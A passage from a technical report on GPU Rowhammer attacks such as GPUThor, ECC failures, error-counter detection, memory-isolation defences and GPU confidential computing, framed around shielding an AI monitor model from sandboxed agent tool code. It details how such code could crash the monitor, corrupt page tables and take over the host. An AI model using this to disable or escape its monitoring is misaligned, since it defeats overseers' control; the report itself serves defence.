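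| Changed positions | Word in memory | Failed checks | What the decoder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 01100110 | none | nothing |
| 5 | 01101110 | 1, 4, whole word | changes position 5 back |
| 3 and 5 | 01001110 | 2, 4 | reports an uncorrectable error |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 01001100 | 1, whole word | changes position 1 |

If only bit 5 changes, checks 1 and 4 fail, and their sum gives the bit's position (1 + 4 = 5). If two bits change, some checks fail but the whole-word check passes. A single change can't cause this, so the decoder detects an error that it can't repair.

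The three changes produce the same check results as a single change in position 1. The decoder therefore flips position 1, which was correct, and the word becomes 11001100. All the checks now pass, but the data reads 0110 instead of 1011. The word has four wrong bits instead of three, and the decoder has recorded one corrected error. A change in stored data that no check reports is called silent corruption.

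### ECC on GDDR6 cards

NVIDIA doesn't publish the error-correcting code its cards use. Lin and colleagues inferred from the pattern of errors on the A6000 that one byte of check bits protects every 16 bytes of data. That ratio accounts for the 6.25% of memory that ECC takes up. In the GPUHammer measurements, ECC also slowed programs by up to 10%.

This inference has a problem because eight check bits can guarantee both single-error correction and double-error detection for at most 120 data bits, and 16 bytes contain 128. Either NVIDIA's code differs in some detail from the description, or it misses some double errors.

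ECC's overhead gives cloud providers a reason to leave it off. Lin and colleagues rented an A4000, an A4500 and an A5000 in the cloud. All three came with ECC off, and the provider didn't let them turn it on. Customers can't follow NVIDIA's advice on such a card, so those who want to should ask about ECC before renting.

Newer cards may have a different kind of protection. Hellstrom (2025), in *Rowhammer Is Coming For Your NVIDIA HPC Cards*, writes that Hopper and Blackwell cards come with on-die ECC enabled by default. On-die ECC corrects errors inside the memory chip, whereas the system-level ECC that NVIDIA recommends corrects them as the GPU reads the data.

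Researchers already knew from CPUs that Rowhammer can defeat ECC. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented attacks on DDR4 servers with ECC memory that August, a month after NVIDIA recommended ECC for its GPUs. Attacks on GPUs hadn't yet changed enough bits to defeat it. Sims reported in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC could only slow GDDRHammer down, though the attack itself assumed ECC was off.

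### Changed bits with ECC off

Earlier GPU attacks divided their activations about evenly between the aggressor rows and the decoy rows they used to get past the chip's built-in defence. GPUThor activates the aggressors more often than the decoys. Attackers had used this approach on CPUs for years, but it had not worked on GPUs because the GPU's memory system tends to merge repeated requests for the same row.

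Lin and colleagues tested four Ampere workstation cards with ECC off. They spent 24 hours on each of four memory banks per card and ran GPUHammer on the same cards for comparison. The last two columns give the time a program needed to gain control of the page tables, including the search for a usable weak bit.

| Card | Changed bits, GPUHammer | Changed bits, GPUThor | GPUThor, per GB | Double errors within 16 bytes | Time with GPUHammer | Time with GPUThor |
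|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

The 387 double errors in the table and the two triple errors on the A5000 are places where ECC would have failed if it had been on. News reports have confused this point. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly reports the same counts as results from cards with ECC on.

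On the same card, GPUThor produced between 143 and 2,602 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer, the first GPU attack. CyberInsider (2026) repeats the claim that the increase was up to 23,500 times, but that figure compares GPUThor on the A5000 with the original GPUHammer result on an A6000. If the A5000's other banks are like the four tested, the card contains about nine million weak bits.

For an operator with ECC off, GPUThor's shorter search matters most. Limiting GPU jobs to a few minutes made GDDRHammer harder, but GPUThor can run within a job of that length.

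### Crashes with ECC on

The researchers could turn on ECC only on the A6000, which they kept in their own laboratory. With ECC on, they attacked four banks again and recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption.

That is about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which forces a GPU reset. If repairs take 0.3 hours on average, a figure from earlier work on cloud GPUs, the card and any monitor running on it would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

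The Next Web reports one reset every two hours. That is roughly the rate at which the researchers found double errors on the A6000 with ECC off, 53 in four days. With ECC on, the actual reset rate was nearly twice as high. The researchers also estimate one crash every 20 minutes for the A5000, whose ECC they couldn't turn on. That estimate matches its 306 double errors in four days, so it may also be too low.

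NVIDIA's cards retire bad memory by marking the affected row after an uncorrectable error and replacing it with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares, and the ninth error in a bank sets a failure flag that makes the card eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty policy. The A6000 reached this point within 18 hours. From then on, uncorrectable errors in that bank persisted through resets and reboots, so an attacker could rely on them.

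For the survey, the researchers rewrote part of the card's stored configuration before each reset so that the card wouldn't retire any rows. An attacker with ordinary user permissions would instead have to use up the spare rows or find weak bits without triggering uncorrectable errors.

### The takeover with ECC on

Reports differ on how well the attack worked with ECC enabled. The Next Web says GPUThor opened a root shell, a command line with full control of the host, on each of the four cards with ECC enabled. Enoch Root of the security company Kaspersky (2026) calls the attack "partially effective".

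The paper supports a narrower claim than The Next Web's. Lin and colleagues report taking over the host from one card, the A6000, with ECC on. They describe the attack as using real memory errors and mention no simulated ones, whereas in GPUBreach they simulated the bit flips on cards where Rowhammer didn't work. They developed two versions of the attack, one for each way ECC can fail.

| | Silent corruption | Uncorrectable error |
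|---|---|---|
| Usable errors found | 1 | 26 of 94 |
| What happens to the attacking program | it keeps running | the GPU stops it after about 10 milliseconds |
| Host takeover reported with IOMMU off | yes, the method doesn't depend on it | yes |
| Host takeover reported with IOMMU on | yes | no |

The silent version works like GPUBreach. Three bits change in a page table entry, ECC changes a fourth, and the GPU uses the corrupted entry as if it were correct. The attacker has as much time as before to mislead the driver.

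More surprisingly, an uncorrectable error can be useful to an attacker. These cards detect the error at once but take about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs already running on the GPU. During that time, the programs can use the damaged page table entry, which detection is supposed to prevent. With the IOMMU off, the researchers needed less than a millisecond to change the host's record of their program's permissions, which gave the program root. It kept root after the GPU crashed.

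A crash therefore doesn't prove that ECC stopped an attack. If an uncorrectable error occurs while untrusted code is using a GPU, the operator should assume that the host may already be compromised, especially if the IOMMU was off.

The 10 milliseconds before the crash are too short to copy a large model. At GPUBreach's reading speed, a program could copy at most about 67 MB, or 0.4% of the 16 GB monitor in the earlier example. It would need control of the host or a silent error to read the rest.

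To close this gap, the GPU would have to stop a program from using damaged data as soon as it detects the error, without waiting for the driver. The paper doesn't say whether NVIDIA could do this on existing cards.

Several conditions limit the result:

- The attacker was the card's only user, which made it easier to predict where the driver would place page tables.
- The four days of preparation revealed weak bits on one particular card, so the attacker must return to the same card to use them.
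- As in GPUBreach, the researchers assumed that the attacker can find the kernel's data in host memory.
- They don't report how often the takeover succeeds over repeated attempts.

The only version of the attack that works with the IOMMU on depends on a single silent error. But the researchers searched only four of the card's 192 to 384 banks, so an attacker who searched longer would probably find more such errors.

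On the example server, the first of these conditions applies when the tool code has a second GPU to itself. Giving the tool code its own A6000, with ECC and the IOMMU both on, keeps the weights off that card, but an attacker with several days could still reach the host through the card. The researchers have shown that tool code sharing a card with the monitor can crash the monitor, but not that it can take over the host with ECC on.

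ECC still makes attacks much harder. On the A6000, it increased the time needed to control the page tables from about a minute to four days. It also still corrects the single-bit flips that GPUHammer used to ruin image classifiers. Operators should leave it on and use the extra time to detect the attack.

### HBM, GDDR6X and GDDR7

GPUThor changed no bits on the other cards that Lin and colleagues tested, including the RTX 4090 (GDDR6X memory), the A30 (HBM2), the L4, the L40 and workstation cards of the newer Ada generation. The team searched only 1 GB of memory per card, but 1 GB of the least vulnerable card in the main experiment contains more than 70,000 weak bits, so the search would have found some on a card with a similar weakness.

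Memory type alone does not predict whether a card is vulnerable. The researchers state in their discussion that every card they tested with GDDR6 and the same family of Ampere chips was vulnerable, but their appendix lists two exceptions, an RTX 3080 laptop card and the A10, a data-center card with the same GPU chip as the A6000. The memory chips or their built-in defences may explain the difference, but an operator can't identify either from the model name.

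A card that showed no bit flips is also not necessarily safe, as GeForge's results on the RTX 3060 showed. GPUThor says that more sophisticated patterns may still work on the cards that resisted its own.

There is even less evidence about GDDR7. The Next Web reports that the researchers found no bit flips on GDDR7 cards, though the researchers' published list of tested cards doesn't include any. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* said that GDDR7 cards seemed safe from the attacks of spring 2026, but neither article cites a test that an operator could rely on.

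Lin and colleagues say that triple errors would still allow a takeover on server cards such as the A100, which many data centers use, because those cards also use SECDED codes. But they didn't test an A100 in this study, and the A30, which has a version of the same chip, showed no errors. GPUHammer had also failed to change any bits on an A100. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA says that the GPUThor patterns caused no flips on cards with HBM2e, the type of memory the A100 uses. The claim therefore describes what would happen if someone changed three bits in one block of A100 memory, which nobody has reported doing.

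The A100 handles uncorrectable errors better than the A6000. It can stop just the program that encountered the error, while the A6000 stops every program on the card. Tool code that caused such an error on an A100 should crash without also crashing a monitor on the same card.

A 2023 laboratory study cited by Lin and colleagues gives some reason for caution about HBM. In it, Olgun and colleagues caused Rowhammer errors in HBM2 and found an undocumented defence inside the chip. They controlled the memory directly with test equipment, so their experiment does not show that a program on a GPU could activate rows fast enough to cause the same errors. The newer HBM3 and GDDR7 support on-die ECC. Lin and colleagues expect this to hide many errors from an attacker but not to stop several bits changing together, since other researchers have already attacked DDR5 memory that has on-die ECC.

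### NVIDIA's August 2026 notice

The researchers reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on April 29, 2026. The Next Web dates the company's response, Security Notice 5873, to August 21, four days before the paper came out. OSG summarises its recommendations:

- turn on system-level ECC on every card that supports it
- turn on the IOMMU and verify that it is restricting DMA
- use data-center products where security matters most
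- watch for corrected and uncorrectable errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows
- review which users and programs share a GPU

In 2025, NVIDIA presented ECC as the main defence. According to OSG, the new notice says operators should not treat ECC alone as complete protection. OSG adds that NVIDIA has not assigned the problem a CVE number, so a scanner that looks only for listed vulnerabilities may miss it. OSG also says a driver update alone won't fully solve it.

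NVIDIA's advice on the IOMMU is sensible but incomplete. NVIDIA says in its notice that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the takeover of the host. The IOMMU blocks the version based on uncorrectable errors, which accounts for 26 of the 27 usable errors in the experiment. It did not block the silent version, which uses the driver weakness from GPUBreach, and OSG's summary mentions no fix for that weakness.

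Operators also have to work out which of their cards are affected. OSG names two GDDR6 cards that its research network has used, the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti, and NVIDIA lists neither as confirmed vulnerable. The GPUThor experiments produced a negative result for the A10, but the RTX 2080 Ti does not appear among the cards tested.

The attack will be easier to repeat once its code is public. The researchers plan to release it on November 15, 2026, the opening day of the conference where they will present the paper, according to The Next Web. GPUThor builds on the GPUBreach code for manipulating page tables, which is already public. Operators who run untrusted code on any of the four vulnerable cards should make their changes before the release.

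### What error counts reveal

With ECC on, an attacker still searching for weak bits leaves traces, because the GPU counts the errors it corrects and an administrator can read the total with NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool. With ECC off, GPUThor changed about 14,300 bits per bank in 24 hours on the A6000, roughly 600 an hour. With ECC on, most of these should appear as corrected errors. A healthy card would normally report far fewer, so a sudden rise while one customer's code is running is a strong warning.

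However, Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops increasing. At 600 errors an hour, that could happen within a working day. An operator who reads the counter every few minutes would see it rise, but one who reads it once a week might find the number unchanged and conclude that the card is stable.

NVIDIA's notice also recommends watching for replaced rows, but these appear only after uncorrectable errors, which the researchers' four-day search avoided. Corrected errors would be the main sign of the attack during the search.

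| Stage of an attack with ECC on | Corrected errors | Uncorrectable errors and replaced rows |
|---|---|---|
| Search for weak bits | rise quickly, then may stop | none if the attacker avoids them |
| Takeover through silent corruption | at least one more | none |
| Takeover through an uncorrectable error | may rise slightly | one error, then a GPU crash |
| Repeated crashes | rise | many, until a bank runs out of spare rows |

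The A6000 reported a triple error as a corrected error, just as the eight-bit decoder would, although The Next Web writes that such an error leaves no trace. The operator therefore sees evidence of a successful repair when the GPU has actually stored or used wrong data. No threshold on the counter can distinguish this false repair from a real one, but comparing a hash of the weights with that of a trusted copy would reveal an error in the weights.

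Ordinary programs can read the same counter, so an attacker could use it to find weak bits. Hiding it from the sandbox would not help much, because a program on the A6000 also runs measurably longer when the GPU corrects an error. The researchers used this delay in their search because reading the counter is far slower.

The counts may be less informative on cards with on-die ECC, because the memory chip repairs some errors before the data reaches the GPU. A low count could mean that nobody is attacking the card or that the chip is correcting the attacker's changes.

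The best time to respond is during the search, before the attacker controls anything. A program on another machine should collect the counts every few minutes and stop the untrusted job if they rise sharply. It should also keep that customer or agent from returning to the same card, since the weak bits found in one job remain useful in the next.

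## Separating memory by physical position, and other repairs

Rowhammer disturbs only rows close to the one a program activates. If the operating system never places two security domains that close together, an attacker who hammers memory can damage only its own data. (A security domain is any set of memory that needs protection from everything outside it, such as one process, one virtual machine or one page table.) Unlike error correction (ECC), separation works no matter how many bits change. Loughlin, Rosenblum and colleagues (2023) warn in *Siloz* that an attacker can use even the errors ECC corrects to learn what a neighbouring row contains. Separation stops this leak too.

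### What guard rows cost

A guard row is an empty row between two domains that absorbs any bit flips. If each domain occupies one row and hammering disturbs only adjacent rows, memory alternates between data rows and guard rows, and half of it is lost. The Half-Double attack flipped bits two rows away, so stopping it takes two guard rows between domains, which use two thirds of the memory. Loughlin and colleagues say recent server memory needs four guard rows, which use 80%.

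Larger blocks lose much less memory to guard rows. The table below uses the 128 GB server from *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (Saxena, Wang and Daglis, 2024). The server spreads each page over many banks, so a "row" here means the rows with the same number in all 128 banks, which together hold 1 MB. Neighbouring blocks share the guard rows between them.

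| Disturbance reaches | Lost if each domain has one row | Lost with blocks of 16 rows | Lost with one 16 GB block |
|---|---|---|---|
| one row | 50% | 6.25% | 0.006% |
| two rows | 67% | 12.5% | 0.012% |
| four rows | 80% | 25% | 0.024% |

The overhead depends on the number of boundaries, so protecting a monitor's 16 GB of weights adds little if they stay in one block. Protecting page tables adds a lot because they consist of many small pages. Keeping the weights together takes some planning, because Saxena and colleagues cite a finding that free memory on servers breaks into small pieces within an hour of running programs.

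### Four systems for CPU memory

Several systems separate domains in CPU memory. The description of CATT below comes from *SoK* (2022), a survey of Rowhammer on common operating systems. The ZebRAM and Citadel figures are mainly from Saxena and colleagues, and the Siloz figures are from Loughlin and colleagues.

| System | What it separates | Memory lost | Effect on speed | Assumption about the chip |
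|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATT | the kernel from user programs | at least one row per bank | probably small, since only placement changes | disturbance does not cross the gap |
| ZebRAM | each row of a virtual machine from the next | 50% to 80% | three times slower with 70% of memory in use | the software knows which rows are neighbours |
| Siloz | virtual machines | 0.024%, or up to about 1.6% on some modules | within 0.5% | disturbance stays inside a subarray |
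| Citadel | processes, or parts of them | 1.6%, plus 5.8% reserved but unused | none measured | disturbance reaches at most two rows |

CATT has low overhead because it needs only one boundary in each bank. On the example server, however, the inference server, the monitor and the tool code are all user programs, so that boundary would not separate them. The kernel's page tables also remain next to one another, which leaves them exposed to the indirect hammering described in *PThammer*. According to *SoK*, RIP-RH gives selected processes their own areas of memory, and ALIS and GuardION isolate memory used for DMA.

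ZebRAM protects every row by setting aside at least half the memory as guard rows. To recover some of this capacity, it uses the guard rows as swap space, a slower store for data that programs don't currently need, and adds error correction or integrity checks. Saxena and colleagues consider this unsafe on modern memory. Attackers have flipped up to seven bits in eight bytes, which is enough to destroy swapped data even if a check detects the damage. A program can also hammer the data rows by repeatedly using the swap space.

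### Siloz: separate subarrays for virtual machines

Each memory bank consists of subarrays, which are grids of typically 512 to 2,048 rows. Rowhammer does not cross from one subarray to the next, so Siloz, a modified Linux hypervisor, uses these boundaries in place of most guard rows. Siloz can't keep a virtual machine in a single subarray, because the memory controller spreads every page over many banks to read from them in parallel. Giving up this parallelism would slow some programs by more than 18%.

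Siloz therefore combines the same-numbered subarrays from every bank into a group. The researchers' server had 192 banks per processor, 1,024 rows per subarray and 8 KiB per row, so each group held 1.5 GiB. Every virtual machine gets one or more groups of its own, and so does the host.

The tables that map a virtual machine's memory to the host's still need protection. A virtual machine that flipped bits in its own tables could reach another machine's memory without hammering that memory. Siloz keeps these tables in one row per bank, inside a block of 32 rows, and leaves the other rows empty. The block accounts for the 0.024% in the table.

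Memory modules do not report the size of their subarrays. Loughlin and colleagues inferred it from Rowhammer attacks that failed at every multiple of 1,024 rows, and a large cloud provider confirmed to them that memory makers can share the figure. Modules also renumber rows internally, for example when a spare row replaces a defective one. Siloz can take affected pages out of use, which slightly reduces the usable memory.

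The groups are large, so small domains waste space. Saxena and colleagues approximated Siloz with their own allocator and found that it left 33% of a server's memory idle under mixed workloads. The waste matters less on the example server, which has only a few large domains.

A sandbox with its own GPU would need further protection. Siloz's prototype handles input and output for its virtual machines in host software, so they cannot start DMA themselves, whereas a passed-through GPU can. Loughlin and colleagues explain that the IOMMU would then have to confine each device's DMA to its virtual machine's own subarray groups. The IOMMU's page tables would need the same protection as the hypervisor's.

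### Citadel: smaller domains

Citadel replaces Linux's memory allocator. It reserves memory in chunks of 16 rows, or 16 MB on the test server, with two guard rows at the start. If a domain grows into the next chunk, that chunk needs no guard rows. Domains of up to 12 MB get memory from a striped region, where two guard rows separate neighboring data rows. Several small domains can safely share one of these data rows, because activating a row also restores the charge in that row.

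The prototype treats each cgroup as a domain. Containers already use cgroups, so a sandbox container would get its own region of memory without changes to the programs inside it. However, the prototype disables memory sharing between domains and does not yet isolate page tables. The researchers only emulated the memory that isolated page tables would use.

Citadel's security proof assumes that hammering reaches at most two rows away. If it reaches four, the allocator needs four guard rows per zone, and the worst-case memory loss with 16-row chunks rises to 25%.

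In *A Simulation-based Evaluation Framework for Inter-VM RowHammer Mitigation Techniques*, Kawasaki and Akiyama (2025) simulated attacks on Siloz and Citadel under three different mappings from addresses to memory locations. Bits flipped only in the attacker's own subarrays under Siloz and only in the guard rows under Citadel. This is evidence that neither design depends on one particular mapping. But the simulator did not allow any row to affect another subarray, so the test could not have exposed a failure of Siloz's main assumption.

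### Errors that travel along columns

In October 2025, *ColumnDisturb* showed that this assumption is false for a different kind of disturbance. Neighbouring subarrays share amplifiers, which connect half the bitlines of one to those of the next. Repeatedly opening a row, or keeping it open, changes the voltage on its bitlines and drains cells along the same columns. One row disturbed up to 3,072 rows across three subarrays. The effect appeared in DDR4 chips from all three major manufacturers and in four HBM2 chips from Samsung.

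In one DDR4 module, the first bit flipped after 63.6 milliseconds, just within the standard refresh period of 64 milliseconds. It was 374 rows from the row the researchers had activated, so neither two nor four guard rows would have protected it.

This is not yet a practical attack on a GPU. The researchers controlled the chips directly with test equipment, and most of their measurements used refresh intervals far longer than normal. The fastest bit flip took twice as long as the 32 milliseconds between GDDR6 refreshes, although the researchers did not test GDDR6. The effect changed bits only from 1 to 0, which usually does less harm to a model's weights than the reverse. But it worsens with heat and with smaller memory cells, so a partition designed for the next decade should allow for it.

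Siloz could guard against column disturbance by leaving an empty subarray group between virtual machines. *CODA* (2026), which proposes a defence against the effect, assumes that it reaches only adjacent subarrays. On that assumption, a virtual machine with 16 groups would need one empty group beside it, leaving about 6% of the memory unused. For a virtual machine with a single group, half would be unused. *CODA* also assumes that consecutive row numbers belong to consecutive subarrays, whereas Siloz relies on each subarray holding a continuous range of rows. If software uses the wrong layout, the rows it leaves empty may not protect the virtual machines.

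Refreshing all memory more often also works, but it greatly reduces memory throughput. For a large DDR5 chip, *ColumnDisturb* estimates that shortening the refresh period from 32 milliseconds to 8 would raise the throughput loss from 10.5% to 42.1%. Refreshing only the rows at risk would reduce the loss to about 12%, but requires new hardware.

### What carries over to GPUs

Lin and colleagues suggest that CATT, ZebRAM, Siloz and Citadel could all help protect GPU page tables if NVIDIA supported them in its driver. Operators can't add this protection themselves, because the driver controls where data goes in GPU memory.

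NVIDIA would also need to know the physical layout of the memory chips. In the GDDRHammer experiments, a row's physical neighbours were up to seven rows away by address, so a gap of two guard rows could miss them. Citadel has a lookup table for translating such row numbers, but someone has to fill it in correctly. Memory makers disclose little about their chips' built-in defences, as Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues complain in *Stop! Hammer Time*, so NVIDIA would probably have to obtain the layout privately.

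A wider gap might work until then. In preliminary tests, Hu and colleagues scanned more than 100 rows around weak cells and found that those more than 20 rows away never caused a flip. A bank has thousands of rows, so leaving 100 empty at each boundary would waste little memory if the card held only a few large blocks. But the evidence comes from a few cells on one card, and a spare row that replaces a defective one may be much farther away.

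Lin and colleagues propose keeping page tables in a fixed area that never contains user data. Only the first 2 MB region of page tables is now far from user data, and later regions come from memory that programs also use.

A fixed area for page tables could be small. A table entry for a 4 KB page takes 8 bytes, so mapping all 48 GB of an A6000 in pages of that size takes 96 MB, or 0.2% of the card, plus a little for the higher levels. The area should include those levels too, since GeForge attacked a page directory. Programs can map the same memory more than once, so the area could still fill up. The driver would then have to refuse new mappings, because putting their table entries in shared memory would undo the separation.

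Lin and colleagues also consider restricting small pages, which would make an attacker use 16 to 256 times as much memory to position the page tables. The restriction could make some accesses to memory shared between the CPU and GPU up to 256 times slower. It would also not stop GDDRHammer, which worked with the default 2 MB pages.

Separating the page tables blocks the takeover but leaves the weights exposed to the simpler GPUHammer attack. If the models and the tool code share a GPU, the driver would need to keep three areas apart:

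| Area of GPU memory | Contents |
|---|---|
| Page tables | every level, for all programs |
| Models | both models' weights and working values, and the library code they run |
| Tool code | its data and its own copy of any library |

The sandbox also needs its own boundary in host memory, separating it from the oversight state and the CPU's page tables. An operator who runs the tool code in a virtual machine could create this boundary with Siloz, whose code is public, but should first check that Siloz supports the server's processor and memory.

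### Repairs that need new hardware

Operators can't install any of the following repairs on an existing card, but they can ask which ones a new card includes and whether they are turned on.

| Repair | What it does | What can still go wrong | Status for GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh management | prevents flips by giving the chip time to refresh victim rows | the controller may not use it, or the chip may refresh the wrong rows | in the GDDR6 and HBM3 standards |
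| Per-row activation counting | prevents flips by finding heavily used rows | rows kept open, and distant victims | in the DDR5 standard; proposed for GPUs |
| Stronger error correction | repairs a few flips and detects some others | more flips than the code can handle | inside HBM3 chips; GDDR7 supports on-die ECC |
| Authentication codes on page tables | detect a changed entry | a crash, and changes to other data | proposed for GPUs |

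Refresh management counts the activations in each bank. When the count gets too high, the controller must stop opening rows in that bank until an ordinary refresh or a refresh management command lowers it. The count does not identify the row responsible, so the chip still has to choose which neighbours to refresh. The delay grows with the number of neighbours refreshed. *ColumnDisturb* gives DDR5 figures of 280 nanoseconds for two rows on each side and 560 for four.

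A standard may include the command without every product using it, as with DDR5 CPUs. Hu and colleagues recommend it for future GPU memory, but at least some GPUs already seem to issue it. Lin and colleagues cite *Not So Refreshing* (2025), which used the mechanism to build a covert channel on GPUs, so the pauses the command causes can carry information between programs. A buyer should ask whether a particular card uses the command.

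Per-row activation counting solves the identification problem, though the chip must update a counter on every activation. When a row's count reaches a threshold, the chip signals the controller, which must respond with a refresh management command.

Counting activations can underestimate the damage from RowPress, an effect in which a row disturbs its neighbours by staying open for a long time. According to *ColumnKeeper* (2026), every row in one manufacturer's newer chips is vulnerable to it, compared with about 60% in older ones. Column disturbance is a bigger problem for this approach because a counter can identify the active row, but refreshing thousands of victims at once takes too long. *ColumnDisturb* estimates that refreshing 3,072 rows takes 215 microseconds, more than 100 times the interval between ordinary refresh commands in GDDR6.

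Stronger error correction uses more check bits. Hu and colleagues report that HBM3 stores 32 check bits for each 272-bit word inside the chip, about 12% extra. The chip also signals whether it corrected one error, corrected several or found one it could not correct. If NVIDIA passes these signals on, an operator could use them to watch for attacks that on-die correction would otherwise hide.

Weaker on-die codes can introduce further errors. *ColumnDisturb* simulated a single-error code of the kind that DDR5 chips may use, although manufacturers keep the real designs secret. The code changed a third bit in 88.5% of 10,000 words that each already had two changed bits. In tests with long refresh intervals, the researchers also found up to 15 changed bits in eight bytes. They suggest that a code with three check bits for every four data bits could repair such errors, but it would require 75%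 more storage and would still fail if two changed bits fell into the same group of seven.

With an authentication code, the hardware calculates a short value from a secret key and a page table entry, stores the value and checks it whenever it reads the entry. An attacker who flips bits without knowing the key can produce a matching value only by luck, however many bits change. The calculation should include the entry's location, so that a valid entry copied from elsewhere also fails the check.

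GPU page table entries may have room for authentication codes. They reserve 46 bits for the page number, but a 48 GB card needs only 24 to number all its pages. An entry that points to host memory may need a few more. Storing the codes in the spare bits would save memory but require changes to the GPU's memory management unit. Lin and colleagues say that authentication codes would fully stop GPUBreach, but they expect the overhead of adapting such CPU defences to depend on a GPU's latency and bandwidth.

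The check must finish before the GPU uses the address, because a late alarm would leave the same gap that GPUThor used to take over a host.

Intel and AMD offer integrity checks for the page tables of virtual machines on some server processors. Loughlin and colleagues point out that these checks detect corruption without preventing it, and that a failed check in Intel's older SGX system locks up the processor. A similar check on a GPU would keep tool code from using a corrupted entry to reach the weights, but tool code might still be able to crash the monitor by corrupting the monitor's page tables.

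## Confidential computing on GPUs, and physical attacks on it

The integrity checks that Intel and AMD offer for page tables are part of confidential computing. An AI developer that rents GPUs can use confidential computing to load a model's weights without letting the cloud provider read them. It doesn't protect those weights from an agent's code running beside them, and it can hide that code from a monitor outside. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with access to a server's memory slots can extract the keys the server uses to prove that the protection is real.

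### How encrypted weights reach the GPU

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but publishes only overviews of how it works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the system's design using an H100. They modified the open parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

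Suppose a developer keeps the 16 GB monitor encrypted in cloud storage and wants to run it on a rented H100. The provider uses Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP to start a protected virtual machine. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that neither the hypervisor nor the host's kernel has. The provider then passes a whole GPU through to the virtual machine, which runs NVIDIA's driver.

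The GPU boots only firmware signed by NVIDIA. The driver and the GPU's management processor then agree on a shared secret and derive a separate key for each kind of traffic between them. An H100 uses 44 such keys.

Before releasing anything secret, the developer uses attestation to verify that both processors are genuine and correctly configured. The CPU signs a report that includes a hash of the software in the protected virtual machine, and the GPU signs a report about its firmware. Each GPU has a unique identity key burned into the chip. At startup, the GPU mixes a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs its report. A program in the virtual machine traces the GPU's certificates back to NVIDIA, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's list of expected values. If these checks pass, the virtual machine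 can put the GPU into service.

The key that decrypts the weights is still on a server elsewhere. In the design described in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the protected virtual machine creates a new key pair and sends the public key to this server in a signed attestation report. If the server accepts the report, it encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back. The provider can copy this reply but cannot decrypt it.

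The virtual machine now decrypts the weights in its own protected memory. The GPU can't read that memory directly, so the driver encrypts the weights again with one of the session keys and places them in a staging buffer in ordinary host memory. The GPU fetches them by DMA, checks that nobody has changed them, decrypts them, and stores them in a protected region that takes up most of its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured about 10 GB per second along this path on the newer B200. At that speed, loading the monitor takes 1.6 seconds.

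A firewall on the GPU blocks the host from the protected region and most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million register locations that the host can address. About 8% returned a value with confidential mode off, but only 1,042 (0.02%) did with it on. NVIDIA does not say what those 1,042 are for.

### Encrypted, or only closed to the host

| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
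|---|---|---|
| Memory of the protected virtual machine | encrypted | encrypted |
| Data moving between CPU and GPU | encrypted | encrypted |
| Commands to the GPU | contents encrypted, queue positions readable | encrypted, queue positions not tested |
| NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs | not encrypted | encrypted |
| GPU memory | not encrypted, but closed to the host | sources disagree |

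NVIDIA lets one protected virtual machine use several H100s, but leaves the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted for speed. A model that spans several H100s is therefore less well protected than one that fits on a single card. Blackwell GPUs fix this by encrypting NVLink traffic.

It is unclear whether Blackwell also encrypts GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that it does. Asad and Grunseid also describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but they leave GPU memory out of their list of what the system encrypts. A customer whose security depends on the answer should get it from NVIDIA in writing.

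Both generations still use the staging buffer. NVIDIA plans to replace it with Trusted I/O, which would let an attested GPU access the protected virtual machine's memory directly. According to Gu and colleagues, neither Hopper nor Blackwell supported this as of driver version 590, and Linux gained the first pieces of it in February 2026. NVIDIA advertises protection across a whole rack of CPUs and GPUs for the Rubin generation, but the tests described here used only H100 and B200 cards.

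A firewall that blocks access to GPU memory doesn't stop Rowhammer, and if the memory is in plaintext, each flip changes a single bit, as in GPUHammer. If the GPU instead encrypted memory in 16-byte blocks without authenticating them, one flip would scramble a whole block, or eight 16-bit weights. An attacker could still ruin the model, but could no longer choose which bit of a page table entry to change.

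The last step of GPUBreach, taking over the host, would probably be harder in confidential mode, though Lin and colleagues did not test this. According to Gu and colleagues, once a compute unit on an H100 has accessed the protected region, the hardware blocks it from all other memory. A corrupted page table entry pointing to the driver's buffers should then cause an error instead of giving access. Nothing comparable protects the weights, because they are in the same region as the attacker's data.

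### What the host can still learn

Gu and colleagues traced six kinds of traffic between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. They found that the host can see when the driver sends commands and when the GPU responds. The host may also be able to repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing the queue positions, even though it can't read the commands' contents. It can also roughly estimate a transfer's size from how long it takes.

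The driver signs its commands to erase freed GPU memory, so the host can't alter them, but nothing protects the signal that the erasing is finished. A host that forged this signal might cause the driver to treat memory as clean before it was erased.

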